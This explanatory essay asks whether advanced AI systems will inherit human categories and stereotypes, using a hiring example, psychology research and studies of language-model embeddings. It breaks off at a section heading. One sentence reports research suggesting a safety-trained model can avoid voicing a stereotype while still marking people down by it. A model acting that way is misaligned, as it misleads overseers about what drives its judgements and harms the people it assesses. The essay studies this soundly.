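# Will Advanced AI Systems Use Human Categories and Stereotypes?

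## The question and the two arguments

People sort things into categories and then assume much about each thing from its category. They do this with animals, tools and illnesses, and with one another, by age, sex, nationality, occupation and much else. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do some work where such sorting matters, such as screening job applications and summarising medical notes. It is an open question whether more advanced systems will keep using human categories and the stereotypes that come with some of them. According to the inheritance argument, a machine trained on human records will learn human labels and assumptions along with everything else in the records. According to the abundance argument, people need rough categories only because their memory, time and attention are limited, so a machine with plenty of all three can do without them.

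Suppose a hiring system has to estimate a job applicant's reliability, measured as the share of scheduled shifts the applicant would turn up for in the first year. The system has a group label, "under twenty-five", and a short work history of two jobs over fourteen months, with a note from one employer about three missed shifts. Young staff at this firm may or may not miss more shifts on average, but many managers assume they do without checking. How much weight should the system give the label relative to the history? Would a far more capable system weigh the two as a human manager does?

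Hodgeson (2023), in *Classification Is A Good Thing (For Humans)*, a short popular essay for the software company AE Studio, asks the general version of this question. Will artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, share the human skill of classifying, and is that a problem? Hodgeson explains the human skill as a means of survival, since our ancestors needed to tell quickly which strangers would feed them and which would club them. That explanation doesn't carry over to a machine that faces no such threat, and the essay offers no replacement, beyond noting that engineers have built machine learning around classification from the start. It ends on a separate worry about how AIs will come to label themselves. Hodgeson also uses "classify" for everything from telling a car from a neighbour to behaving as a grandparent should, which is too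 broad for the two arguments.

### Categories, labels and stereotypes

A category is a class of things that someone treats alike for some purpose. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch gives a similar definition in her 1978 chapter *Principles of Categorization*, where to categorise a thing is to consider it, for the purpose at hand, equivalent to the other members of the category and different from non-members. A label is the word or mark that assigns a thing to a category. The same label can stand for different categories. For example, two firms may both write "young" on a file but mean different ages.

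A coarse category ignores more differences among its members than a fine one does. "Under twenty-five" is coarser than "under twenty-five, holding a second job, two bus rides from the warehouse". Rosch describes reasons for using both kinds. Fine categories let their user predict more about each member. Coarse categories save effort by reducing endless differences to a number the mind can handle, and they also leave out differences that are irrelevant to the task. Unlimited memory would remove the need to save effort, but an applicant's shoe size would still be irrelevant to a hiring decision.

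Categories are useful because they let people make inferences. Anyone who categorises an object as an apple can infer how it will taste and that it will bruise if dropped, an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Stereotypes support the same kind of inference about people. A stereotype is a set of traits that someone presumes a person has because of the group they belong to. Some writers use the word more widely. *Stereotypical Reasoning*, a paper on the logic of such inferences, follows the philosopher Hilary Putnam in applying the word to tigers, and calls the use of stereotypes probably the central tool in achieving intelligence. The narrower sense, about people, is the usual one in psychology and the relevant one for the hiring system. Within this sense, the philosopher Webster separates the generalisation ("young workers miss shifts") from the act of stereotyping,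 which is using it to infer something about one individual ("so this applicant will"). Individuating information is evidence about the particular person rather than the group, such as the applicant's thin work history.

A stereotype need not be false. Psychologists once defined stereotypes as inaccurate, but *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, points out that stereotypes, as researchers have used the term, cannot all be false. Researchers have counted almost any belief about a group as a stereotype, and if all such beliefs were false, it would be false both that two groups differ and that they do not. In *What's Wrong with Stereotypes?*, the philosopher Erin Beeghly also rejects the view that stereotypes must be false, which she calls the falsity hypothesis. This view is also impractical,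 because we would have to check the firm's attendance figures before we could say whether the hiring system stereotypes.

Morehouse (2025) observes in *Stereotypes that Dumbfound* that a stereotype can reflect a real average difference between groups and still make it harder to judge an individual accurately. For example, young staff might miss twice as many shifts as older staff on average, even though most young staff miss hardly any.

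Stereotyping is also distinct from hostility. The textbook chapter in Maricopa Community Colleges' *Stereotypes, Prejudice and Discrimination* classifies stereotypes as thoughts, prejudice as feeling and discrimination as behaviour, and notes that each can occur without the others. For example, a manager who likes young people may still assume they oversleep. An AI system could therefore use stereotypes whether or not it has any feelings about anyone.

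### The inheritance argument

A large language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Training adjusts the strengths of these connections, called weights. In pre-training, developers feed the model a stretch of text, and it assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. An algorithm compares those probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. The developers repeat this over an enormous body of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the network forms its own internal representations, which are patterns of activity that encode the input in ways useful for the task. Developers do not write in rules such as "nurses work in hospitals". They then usually train the model further, on chosen examples and by rewarding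 the outputs that people prefer, so that it follows instructions and behaves acceptably.

With that in hand, the inheritance argument runs as follows.

1. The machine learns from records that people made.
2. People sorted those records under their own labels and wrote their own presumptions into them.
3. Predicting the records well requires learning both the labels and the presumptions.
4. The machine then uses what it has learned in its own judgements.
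5. So the machine will judge under human labels and with human presumptions.

It is hard to dispute that current language models learn from human records, but this could become less true. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two trends that might make models less dependent on those records: developers increasingly train on artificially generated data, and they reward models for answers that a computer can check, as in mathematics and programming. Checking a proof, for example, doesn't involve presumptions about young workers. But developers also train models to imitate the outputs of other models, which may pass on human presumptions indirectly.

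*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) provides the best-known evidence for the claims about what the records contain and what prediction requires. It studied word embeddings, an older and simpler technique than a language model, in which an algorithm places each word at a point in space so that words used in similar contexts lie close together. The text used contained recoverable traces of human associations, some morally neutral (people like flowers better than insects), some prejudiced, and some accurate. Narayanan gives an example of the accurate kind in *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. For fifty occupations, the closeness of the occupation word to feminine words was enough to predict what percentage of American workers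 in that job were women.

Narayanan adds that algorithms have no good way of telling prejudices from facts. This is because a text predictor is trained to predict what people write. If people keep writing that the new kid overslept again, a model will predict their text better by giving that sentence a higher probability, whether or not new kids oversleep.

Sources differ on how strong a conclusion this supports. According to the blog post, AI "will inevitably imbibe these biases". Bryson (2016), writing about the same work, expected AI built from large bodies of text to absorb all aspects of meaning, including prejudice. The draft's title included the claim that language corpora "necessarily contain human biases", but the title published in *Science* omitted "necessarily". The more recent *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* says only that models may inherit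 stereotypical content. The softer wording seems right, because finding an association in one kind of learner is good evidence that the text contains it, but weaker evidence that every learner must pick it up.

The larger gap in the argument is the step from learning human categories and stereotypes to using them. Someone can accept the argument up to that step and still deny the conclusion. Narayanan himself does not treat the step as inevitable. He proposes leaving the machine's representation of language alone and changing how, or whether, the machine acts on it, much as people can learn not to act on their own biases.

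### The abundance argument

The opposing argument starts from why people categorise.

1. People rely on coarse categories because their memory, time and attention are scarce.
2. An advanced machine has plenty of memory, time and attention.
3. A system will drop a habit once the only reason for it has gone.
4. So an advanced machine will not rely on coarse categories.

Psychologists have a fair amount of evidence that people rely more on categories when time or mental resources are scarce. *Harmonic Analysis of Social Cognition* (2021) reviews studies in which people used categories more, and information about individuals less, when they were under time pressure or at a bad time of day for them. In one experiment, participants read traits (such as lazy or polite) of named individuals who all belonged to an invented people, the Dallonians. They organised what they had read by individual when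 there was little to remember, but around the Dallonians as a whole when there was a lot. *Group reciprocity and the evolution of stereotyping* (2022) models the same idea mathematically. Each player keeps track of who has helped them, storing a small social circle one by one and lumping everyone else into groups. A player's evolutionary fitness falls exponentially with the amount of information their strategy requires, so lumping people together reduces this loss.

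In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) traces much of what is distinctive about human intelligence to limited time, limited computation and limited communication between brains. He argues that because machines escape these limits, they may lack the traits that go with them. One of his examples is Rubik's cube. The fastest human solvers memorise between a few dozen and a few hundred sequences of moves, and make the problem manageable by working through intermediate goals such as finishing one side. They take around fifty moves. Computer analysis has found a solution of at most twenty moves from every starting position, but those solutions are stored in a gigantic table with little structure that a person could learn.

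Griffiths writes about subgoals, fast learning and teaching, not stereotypes. The abundance argument extends his reasoning by treating "under twenty-five" like "finish one side first", as a rough stage that a better-equipped solver can skip. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the purest form of this idea in his essay *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*, where he asks why anyone who already had the full probability distribution over things and their traits would bother to draw boundaries. His own point, though, is that the distribution comes from drawing the boundaries.

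The main problem with the abundance argument is its assumption that people use stereotypes only to save mental effort. *An information bottleneck view of social stereotype use* (Taylor-Davies and Quillien) describes two long-standing camps among psychologists. Resource-based accounts support this assumption, since they treat stereotypes as a way to save effort. Fit-based accounts hold that people use a category to the extent that it matches real structure in the social world, given what they are trying to do. If the fit-based view is even partly right, extra memory would not remove every reason to use stereotypes.

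Economists offer a third explanation, statistical discrimination, which *Overconfidence and Prejudice* (2019) describes as the main economic approach to stereotypes. In this account, people use the information they have correctly but still draw on group membership because they know too little about the individual. More memory would not tell an employer more about an applicant with only fourteen months of work history. Griffiths allows for something similar, since he expects machines to resemble human learners more closely where data are scarce or where a system must adapt quickly to a new individual.

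Habits may also persist after the reasons for them are gone. Roughly speaking, training removes what lowers the model's performance on the training task, so a presumption that doesn't lower it may stay.

The two arguments could both be partly right, because they address different questions. The inheritance argument is about where a machine's categories come from, and it would hold even if the categories were useless. The abundance argument is about whether the machine needs them, and it assumes that the purpose of classification is to save effort. A hiring system might learn the presumption about young workers from text, rely on it when a file is nearly empty, and give it no weight when the file is full.

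### Knowing, speaking with and relying on a category

Three things a machine might do with a human category are easy to confuse. It might know the category, meaning it can report what people put under the label and what they presume about the members. For example, the hiring system can correctly say what managers tend to think of workers under twenty-five. It might speak with the category, using the label because the people it deals with use it. For example, the system's summary mentions age group because the manager's form has a box for it. Or it might rely on the category, so that the label affects its own estimate of how many shifts the applicant will miss.

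People, at least, can know a stereotype without relying on it, though the two are not fully separate. In *Stereotypes and Prejudice*, Devine (1989) asked forty white psychology students to list, anonymously, the content of the cultural stereotype of Black people, whatever they themselves believed. Devine then used a questionnaire on racial attitudes to split them into a more and a less prejudiced half. The two halves listed much the same things. No difference between them was statistically significant, and two judges could not reliably tell which half had written the lists. With about twenty students in each half, Devine could easily have missed moderate differences (55 per cent of the more prejudiced half listed "lazy", against 75 per cent of the others), but nothing in the lists suggests that the less prejudiced students knew the stereotype less well.

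In another experiment, Devine found that a stereotype can affect the judgement of people who know it but reject it. When she activated the stereotype in a way that participants could not consciously monitor, people low and high in prejudice both judged ambiguous behaviour in line with it.

What a system says about a group can also differ from what it relies on to judge the group's members, and in a machine the further training gives a specific reason to expect this. According to *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, that training effectively suppresses overt stereotypes, so a model could avoid saying that young people are unreliable and still mark them down. Conversely, a system whose estimate ignores age might mention it because the manager asked.

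The two arguments bear unevenly on whether a machine will know human categories, speak in them, and rely on them. The premises about records and prediction, if true, show that it will know them, and ample memory is no obstacle, since it leaves room for every stereotype people have written down. Whether it speaks in them depends largely on its audience, and a machine that works with people has reason to use their words however much computing power it has. The real disagreement is over whether it will rely on them. In the hiring case, one can test for this by changing "under twenty-five" to "over forty", keeping the work history the same, and seeing whether the estimate changes. If it does, the system is relying on the label, and whether it is right to do so depends on what the label adds to fourteen months of work history.

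## What people use categories for

People use categories to save effort, as the abundance argument assumes, but also to infer what they have not observed, to talk to one another and to decide what to do. A manager might write "under twenty-five" on a file for any of these reasons.

### Saving effort

The view that stereotypes save effort goes back at least to the journalist Walter Lippmann's *Public Opinion* (1922). Sherman, Lee and colleagues' *Stereotype Efficiency Reconsidered* (1998) quotes his explanation that "there is neither time nor opportunity for intimate acquaintance". Instead, Lippmann wrote, people notice a trait that marks a familiar type and fill in the rest from the stereotypes they already hold. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954) that the mind tends to sort events into the broadest categories that still let a person act. Rosch later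 proposed two general principles of categorisation, one of which is that a system of categories should give the most information for the least mental effort.

If stereotypes save effort, people who use them should have more left for other tasks. Macrae, Milne and Bodenhausen tested this in *Stereotypes as energy-saving devices* (1994) by giving participants two tasks at once. Participants formed an impression of a person from a series of traits while listening to a recording about the geography and economy of Indonesia. Some of them also saw a label for the person, such as "doctor" or "skinhead". Those who saw a label remembered more of the traits that fitted the stereotype and did better on a multiple-choice test about Indonesia.

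In a second experiment, the researchers presented the labels subliminally and found the same benefit. Participants did not consciously see the labels, so the benefit does not seem to depend on deciding to use them as a shortcut. A third experiment replaced the Indonesia test with a measure of how fast participants reacted to a signal while forming their impressions, and again the labels appeared to free up attention.

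These results may be less reliable than their fame suggests. Henesy (2021) repeated the first experiment with similar materials in an undergraduate thesis at Appalachian State University, *Do Stereotypes Simplify Cognitive Processing?*, and found that labels did not help with the second task. One student replication does not overturn three experiments, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on them alone.

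There is broader evidence that people stereotype more when they have less mental capacity to spare. Sherman and colleagues list anxiety and even good moods, along with time pressure, as conditions that have this effect. But these findings do not directly show that stereotyping saves effort for other tasks. A tired manager might judge someone by age because reading the file is too hard, and still have no more energy for the next file.

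People who use a stereotype to save effort may still pay attention to the individual. In their first experiment, Sherman and colleagues asked 54 students to form an impression of someone from a stereotyped group. The students read descriptions of ten behaviours that fitted the stereotype and ten that contradicted it, at their own pace. Half the students were also kept busy with a second mental task. Across the first three experiments, busy participants gave more attention to the behaviours that contradicted the stereotype. Many psychologists had thought of a stereotype as a filter, which would have led busy participants to skip those behaviours. In a later experiment, busy participants were better at extracting the meaning of the behaviours that fitted.

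The researchers' explanation is that a stereotype makes expected information easy to understand, which leaves more attention for the unexpected. So a busy manager who assumes that young people miss shifts might look longer at a young applicant's perfect attendance record, but might still give it little weight.

### Inferring what has not been observed

Sherman and colleagues point out that stereotypes are efficient in two ways. Treating the members of a group as equivalent reduces how much a person has to attend to. Knowing someone's group also lets a person infer traits they have not seen. Only the first benefit depends on attention being limited, since even someone with unlimited attention cannot observe behaviour that hasn't happened yet.

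Such inferences work because certain traits tend to occur together, which is Rosch's second principle. In her example, wings occur with feathers more often than with fur, so someone who has seen only the feathers can expect wings.

The blogger Zack Davis uses accents to argue that categories do more than reduce mental load. Suppose a listener notices that a woman pronounces "r" only when a vowel follows it. The listener could describe her speech sound by sound, or say that she has a British accent. Davis argues that the longer description would not be any more useful to the listener. After recognising the accent, the listener can predict how she will pronounce vowels she has not yet said, and guess where she grew up.

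Another participant in the same discussion replied that the label "British" can easily cause offence or lead to wrong predictions, when the listener knows only some patterns of pronunciation. In this participant's view, everything anyone knows is already a simplification of reality, and how much further to simplify depends on the use. For example, "British" is enough to decide how to spell "colour" in a letter to the woman, but a dialect coach would need to know much more.

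Davis seems right that the category supports real inferences, but the example doesn't show that a coarse category is the best one for making them. Most Londoners and most Australians drop an "r" that many Scots pronounce. A listener with better hearing and memory would place the woman in London or Leeds, and would then predict her other vowels more accurately than someone who identified her only as "British". That listener would still be inferring unheard sounds from a category, though a finer one.

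### Communicating with others

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke asks why most words are general when everything that exists is particular. Part of his answer is that nobody could remember a separate name for every bird, tree and grain of sand. Some generals are said to have known every soldier in their army by name, but nobody has tried to name each crow that flies overhead. Locke also considered what would happen if memory were no obstacle.

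Locke then argues that such names would be useless even if people could remember them all. A word works in conversation only if it brings to the hearer's mind the idea the speaker has in mind. The name of a particular thing can do this only if the hearer already knows that thing. Suppose a manager remembers all three hundred people who have worked at the warehouse, and tells a new colleague that an applicant is "another Tamsin". The colleague never met Tamsin, so the comparison is no help. The description "young, punctual, hates mornings" is less exact, but the colleague can understand it.

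Locke's third argument is that a name for every particular thing, even if feasible, would do little to improve what people know. He says knowledge starts from particular things but grows by general views, which require people to put things into sorts. So in Locke's account, people would still need general words for communicating and learning even if they didn't need them to save memory.

Locke thinks people also need names for particular things. They name people, cities and rivers because they often need to mention a particular one, and jockeys name their horses for the same reason. He says that if everyone had as much reason to talk about particular horses as about particular people, horses' names would be as familiar as people's names.

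Speakers need shared words to communicate, but it doesn't follow that they need coarse words or the ones they have now. "Under twenty-five" is useful between two managers because both know what it means, but they would understand "born in March" just as well. A manager can also use an age label in conversation without relying on it.

### Choosing actions

Sometimes it makes sense to treat two things alike because they call for the same response. In one study that Rosch summarises, participants described in detail the movements they make when they use various objects. People sit down on kitchen chairs and living-room chairs in essentially the same way, but they make few movements that are common to all furniture. So for someone who just wants to sit down, "chair" is a useful category, "furniture" is too broad, and "kitchen chair" adds no useful detail.

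The right way to group things changes when the available actions or their consequences change. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 are the same chemical element, and most chemical work doesn't require telling them apart, but building a reactor does.

If categories are only for choosing actions, it might be possible to do without them. A reader makes this case in the discussion below Zack Davis's short story *Blegg Mode*. The story is about a worker who sorts objects in a factory. Most of the blue, furry, egg-shaped ones ("bleggs") contain the metal vanadium, and most of the red, smooth cubes ("rubes") contain palladium. Davis wrote it as an allegory about gender categories, and some of the discussion is about that, but this exchange is about sorting in general. Let X be everything the worker can observe about an object, Y what the worker cannot observe, such as the metal inside, and U the value of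 putting the object in a given bin. The reader's rule is to choose bin A over bin B whenever

E[U_A(X,Y) | X] > E[U_B(X,Y) | X].

The worker should put the object in the bin with the higher expected value, given everything observable about it. This rule doesn't use the categories "blegg" or "rube", so the reader concludes that categories are at best "helpful heuristics".

A hiring system could follow the same rule. It would estimate an applicant's attendance from the whole file, then choose whichever of hiring and not hiring had the higher expected value. Applicants with expected attendance of 92 and 94 per cent might both get offers. The system would in effect put them into one category, "people to hire", but only after making a separate estimate for each. That category need not match any label that managers use.

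Davis accepts the rule but replies that the story is about agents with limited computing power, who need good heuristics. Davis adds that the best heuristic depends on how the objects vary. If nearly all of them are close to one of two types, an ordinary-language description of the best sorting rule would naturally mention two categories. If colours and shapes vary continuously, it would instead mention a score and some cut-offs.

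So the reader's rule still works for a machine that can calculate the expected values. But the rule assumes that the worker can already estimate which metal is inside an object from its visible features. To do that, the worker must have learned from other objects that blue eggs tend to contain vanadium. The rule lets the worker choose a bin without using categories, but the worker still has to infer the metal from similar objects.

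### Resource accounts and fit accounts

Resource accounts and fit accounts differ on how much of stereotyping the first purpose explains. Penelope Oakes, one of the main critics of resource accounts, sets out the fit account in her chapter of the *Blackwell Handbook of Social Psychology*, edited by Brown and Gaertner. In her account, people always categorise, even when they see someone as an individual, but they do so at different levels. Whether they see individuals or groups depends on how well the groups fit what they observe and on what they are ready to see.

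Oakes divides fit into two parts. Comparative fit is high when the differences between groups are larger than the differences within them. Normative fit is high when those differences also match what the perceiver expects of the groups. The perceiver's goals, motives and background beliefs make up their readiness to use a category. Suppose all the young staff at a meeting ask for evening shifts and all the older staff ask for mornings. If the manager is drawing up a rota and expected roughly this, the manager will probably see two age groups. If young and older staff are equally likely to ask for either shift, the manager will see individuals. Fit and readiness explain both outcomes, regardless of how tired the manager is.

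An experiment by Oakes, Alex Haslam and Kate Reynolds shows how much a category can change with its context. Students at the Australian National University read about six students at a Catholic university, a group with a reputation for conservatism. Some participants also expected to read about members of Call to Australia, an extremely conservative religious party. Those participants considered more progressive traits typical of the Catholic students than the other participants did. This is hard to explain if a stereotype is a fixed list of traits that people look up to save time.

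Nolan, Haslam and colleagues tested the resource account more directly in *An Examination of Resource-Based and Fit-Based Theories of Stereotyping Under Cognitive Load* (1999). Participants learned who said what and later tried to match statements to speakers. If they tended to confuse speakers from the same group, they had probably been thinking of the speakers in terms of their groups. In the first experiment, most speakers fit their group's stereotype, and the researchers kept some participants busier than others with extra tasks. If the resource account were right, busier participants would have stereotyped more. Instead, stereotyping fell steadily as participants got busier. In the second experiment, changing how long participants saw the material did not affect stereotyping.

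These results count against the claim that less capacity always means more stereotyping, but they don't show that capacity is irrelevant. Participants who were too busy to remember a speaker may also have been too busy to remember the speaker's group. Oakes goes further, arguing from this and similar work that applying a category to someone is an act of interpretation that takes considerable mental resources. If she is right, a machine with more resources might use group categories more, contrary to the abundance argument.

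A weakness of the fit account is that a category can fit what a person believes without fitting the facts. Oakes discusses a 1976 experiment by Duncan in which white participants watched one man give another an ambiguous shove. They tended to see the shove as fooling around when the man who gave it was white and as violent when he was Black. Oakes argues that psychologists can object to this judgement on political grounds but can't call it a failure of the categorisation process, because everyone interprets events from some point of view.

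This seems too lenient. There is a fact about whether one man is about to hurt another, and someone with wrong expectations will misjudge it more often. A machine could make the same kind of mistake if its categories fit the beliefs in its training text better than they fit the people it has to judge.

Both accounts are about understanding other people, but people also use groups to define themselves. In an experiment that Oakes describes, Henri Tajfel and colleagues divided schoolboys into groups on essentially meaningless grounds and asked them to share out rewards between anonymous others. The boys favoured members of their own group, even when this meant their group got less than it could have. They were not short of time, and they could learn nothing useful about the other boys from the groups. It isn't clear whether a machine would have any reason to use categories to define itself.

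### The information bottleneck

Taylor-Davies and Quillien argue that the resource and fit accounts are compatible. They do this with the information bottleneck, a formal model that Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced in 1999. The model is about someone who has to summarise an input and then use only the summary to predict something. Let X be the input, Z the summary and Y the thing to predict. In the hiring case, X could be an applicant's work history, Y whether the applicant will turn up for at least nine shifts in ten, and Z whatever the manager still remembers after closing the file. The best summary keeps as much information as possible about Y, within a limit C on how much it keeps about X:

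choose Z to maximise I(Y;Z), subject to I(X;Z) ≤ C.

Here I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The usual unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all applicants are reliable, meaning that they would turn up for at least nine shifts in ten. A manager who knows nothing about an applicant then has one bit of uncertainty about whether the applicant is reliable. Suppose also that half of all work histories are strong and half are weak, and that 90 per cent of applicants with strong histories are reliable but only 10 per cent of those with weak ones. Once the manager knows whether an applicant's history is strong or weak, the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. The strength of the history therefore provides 1 − 0.47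 = 0.53 bits of information about reliability.

An age label might carry much less information. Suppose half of the applicants are under twenty-five, and 40 per cent of that half are reliable, compared with 60 per cent of the older half. Knowing an applicant's age group reduces the uncertainty about their reliability from 1 bit to about 0.97 bits, so the label carries only about 0.03 bits. Even a gap of twenty percentage points between two groups is little help in predicting whether any one member is reliable.

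To see the effect of the limit, suppose there are really four equally common kinds of work history. The share of applicants who are reliable is 95 per cent for A, 85 per cent for B, 15 per cent for C and 5 per cent for D. The manager could remember exactly which kind an applicant has, or merge some of the kinds.

| What the manager remembers | Information about the history, I(X;Z) | Information about reliability, I(Y;Z) |
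|---|---|---|
| Which of the four histories it was | 2 bits | 0.55 bits |
| Whether it was one of A and B, or one of C and D | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| Whether it was one of A and C, or one of B and D | 1 bit | 0.01 bits |
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0 bits |

If the manager can keep only one bit, the best of these options is to merge A with B and C with D. This halves what the manager has to remember and loses only about 0.02 bits of information about reliability. Merging A with C and B with D takes just as much memory but is almost useless. If the manager can keep two bits, remembering all four kinds separately is better.

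In this example, the resource account is about the limit on memory, and the fit account is about why merging A with B works so much better than merging A with C. The perceiver's goal also matters, because it determines Y. A manager who wanted to know who would accept night shifts might need to merge the histories differently. Taylor-Davies and Quillien suggest that both accounts are therefore partly right. In their simulation, the use of group labels depended on both capacity and how well the groups predicted behaviour. They suggest that evolution, development or learning has given people habits that roughly solve this formula, not that people solve it in their heads.

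The formula also gives a precise version of the abundance argument. Once the limit is high enough for the summary to include the whole input, merging histories can't improve the prediction and may make it worse. If two histories predict exactly the same thing, merging them leaves the prediction unchanged.

However, the model covers only part of what people use categories for. Taylor-Davies and Quillien assume that the observer already knows what traits to expect in each group, so they leave out the problem of learning this from a limited number of cases. Their model also doesn't require the summary to make sense to anyone else. A manager could record the four histories as four symbols that only she understands and score equally well under the formula, although a colleague would find them useless.

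### What ample resources would change

An AI system with enough resources for a task would not need to save effort by using categories. A hiring system that can read every page of every file does not need to use age to decide which pages to skip. It might still do so out of habit, but there would be no benefit.

A machine with more memory would still need to infer what it has not observed, such as an applicant's attendance next year. The extra memory could let it compare the applicant with a much narrower set of past staff, such as people with similar jobs and commutes, and it might then learn little more from the applicant's age. But it would still be judging the applicant partly by what other people did.

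Machines that work with people would also still need categories to communicate, because people need familiar words and summaries short enough to read. Machines communicating with each other might need them much less. Locke objected to giving every particular thing its own name because the hearer might not know the thing. But two computers with access to the same staff records can refer to a person by employee number, and each can look up that person's record. They would need general terms if one of them lacked access to the record.

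A machine choosing actions would still treat different cases alike, because there are usually far fewer possible responses than cases. A firm that can only hire or reject must sort all applicants into two groups, however much computing power it has. But with enough resources, the machine could estimate each case separately before choosing, and it would not need a category like "under twenty-five" to do so.

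Coarse categories have purposes besides saving effort, so the abundance argument doesn't work as a general argument. It is more plausible to claim only that a machine with ample resources would have less reason to use coarse categories and would often do better with finer ones. The inheritance argument doesn't depend on any of these purposes, since imitation alone could pass on an assumption that served none of them.

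## Do models trained on human text acquire human categories?

Objects, words and colours give a cleaner test of the inheritance argument than social groups do. Developers train language models to avoid offensive remarks about people, but they have little reason to hide what a model has learned about objects. If the argument is right about records and prediction, a model trained on human text should group chairs with tables and robins with sparrows without being given a list of categories.

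If a model trained on human text groups things the way people do, there are at least two possible explanations. It may have copied the groupings from the text. Or it may share an inductive bias with people, meaning a tendency to favor certain groupings over others that fit the same data.

### Everyday objects

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than forty language models with human judgements that psychologists collected in the 1970s. Rosch gathered two of the three sets of judgements, and Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg gathered the third. The sets cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture, birds and clothing, and record each item's category and how typical of that category people considered it. For example, people thought an orange was a very typical fruit and a squash a much less typical one.

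Shani and colleagues grouped the models' embeddings of the items (their positions in space) using a standard algorithm, k-means, which divides points into a chosen number of groups so that each point lies close to the centre of its group. It used no information about the human categories except their number. The researchers then scored how well the groups matched the human categories, from 0 for the match expected by chance to 1 for a perfect match.

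Every model did better than chance. The average score was about 0.45 for embeddings at the model's input, where context has no effect yet, and about 0.55 at each model's best internal layer. Size made little difference. BERT, a 2018 model with 340 million weights, scored 0.60, which equalled or beat models a hundred times larger. Word2Vec and GloVe, two older word-embedding methods, came close to the best scores of recent language models. In one model with published snapshots from throughout its training, the match reached 80 per cent of its final level in the first tenth of training.

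These results support the premise that a machine learns human categories, at least broad ones, by learning to predict text. They also suggest that these categories are easy to learn, because Word2Vec and GloVe recover much of the human grouping just from which words appear near each other.

The models matched people less well on how typical each item is of its category. The researchers measured how close the embedding of each item, such as "robin", was to the embedding of its category, such as "bird", and compared the results with human typicality ratings. BERT's correlation with the ratings was 0.38, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but most models of the kind that now write text and answer questions scored below 0.15. The layers that best separated the categories matched the typicality ratings less well than the input layer did.

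These models might still rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin if asked. The psychologists asked people about typicality directly, whereas Shani and colleagues measured the distance between two embeddings. A model may encode information that this distance doesn't reflect. The method also requires access to a model's embeddings, so the researchers could not test the leading commercial models.

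The third comparison was about efficiency. The researchers scored each way of sorting the items X into categories C by adding two costs:

I(X;C) + β × (average squared distance between an item and the centre of its category).

The score is the sum of two terms, and lower is better. The first term is the mutual information between item and category, which is higher for finer categories. The second, weighted by β, is higher when a category groups items with very different embeddings. With β set to 1, the groups that k-means found in the models' embeddings scored better than the human categories, however many groups the researchers allowed. The researchers concluded that language models compress aggressively, while people keep less efficient categories that are more useful for flexible reasoning.

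This conclusion is weaker than the other two, because the measure favours the models. It uses distances between points in a model's own embedding space, and k-means works by making those distances small. Human categories would probably look loose by this standard even if they fitted the actual furniture and birds better. Models' efficiency scores also did not correlate with their performance on a broad test of knowledge.

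### Colour words

Human categories look much more efficient when researchers measure them against human perception. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) measured colour categories this way in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*. They combined the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named the same 330 coloured chips, with similar data for American English.

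They modelled naming as a game between two people. The speaker has only a rough idea of a colour in mind, because people cannot tell very similar colours apart. The speaker says one word, and the listener uses it to infer the likely colour. The word is the summary in this version of the information bottleneck. A vocabulary's complexity is how much information its words carry about what the speaker had in mind, and its accuracy is how much information they give the listener about the actual colour. Adding words can make a vocabulary more accurate, but it also makes it more complex.

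For each level of complexity, the researchers calculated the highest accuracy that any vocabulary could achieve. All the languages came close to this limit, falling short of the best possible trade-off by 0.18 on average, compared with 0.70 under an earlier theory that measured complexity by counting common colour words. The boundaries between colour categories in the theoretically best vocabularies were also similar to those in the real ones. To match a language, the researchers adjusted only one number, the weight on accuracy relative to complexity. When this weight is low, the best vocabulary has a single word for all colours. As it rises, the categories split one after another.

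One possible weakness is that the model needs an estimate of how often people want to talk about each colour, which the researchers derived from the naming data. To guard against circularity, they checked the result on languages they had left out of the estimate.

Zaslavsky and colleagues studied colour categories using similarities from a standard model of human vision, while Shani and colleagues studied object categories using similarities from language models' embeddings. They seem to disagree about whether human categories are efficient, but a category that is efficient for human vision can be inefficient for a system that represents similarities differently.

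### Copying English colour names

If human colour words are nearly optimal, a language model could arrive at similar ones either by copying English or through its own bias towards efficient categories. In *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2025) tried to distinguish these explanations with two experiments.

The first test was of English colour naming. The researchers gave 39 models the 330 chips one at a time, as three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue, and asked them to choose a colour name from a list of fourteen. (Models that accept images also saw patches of colour in a separate test.) Google's Gemini 2.0 and the largest version of its Gemma 3 came close to how Americans name colours. Many others did badly, including Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights. Within each family, larger models tended to do better, as did those with further training to follow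 instructions. The researchers also followed one model through its training and found that pre-training on text improved the match only slightly, while most of the improvement came from the instruction training.

This is a problem for a simple version of the inheritance argument. These models were trained on huge amounts of English, in which colour words are common, yet many still could not apply the words as English speakers do. Some may have learned how people use "teal" but been unable to connect it to three numbers. Even so, learning to predict text did not guarantee that a model could sort new cases into the right human categories.

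Some of the models that did not match the English pattern still produced orderly systems. Two of them divided the colours much as Mayoruna does, an Amazonian language in the survey. Their training data is unlikely to have included much Mayoruna, so the similarity was a hint that copying was not the full explanation.

### Passing invented colour words down a chain

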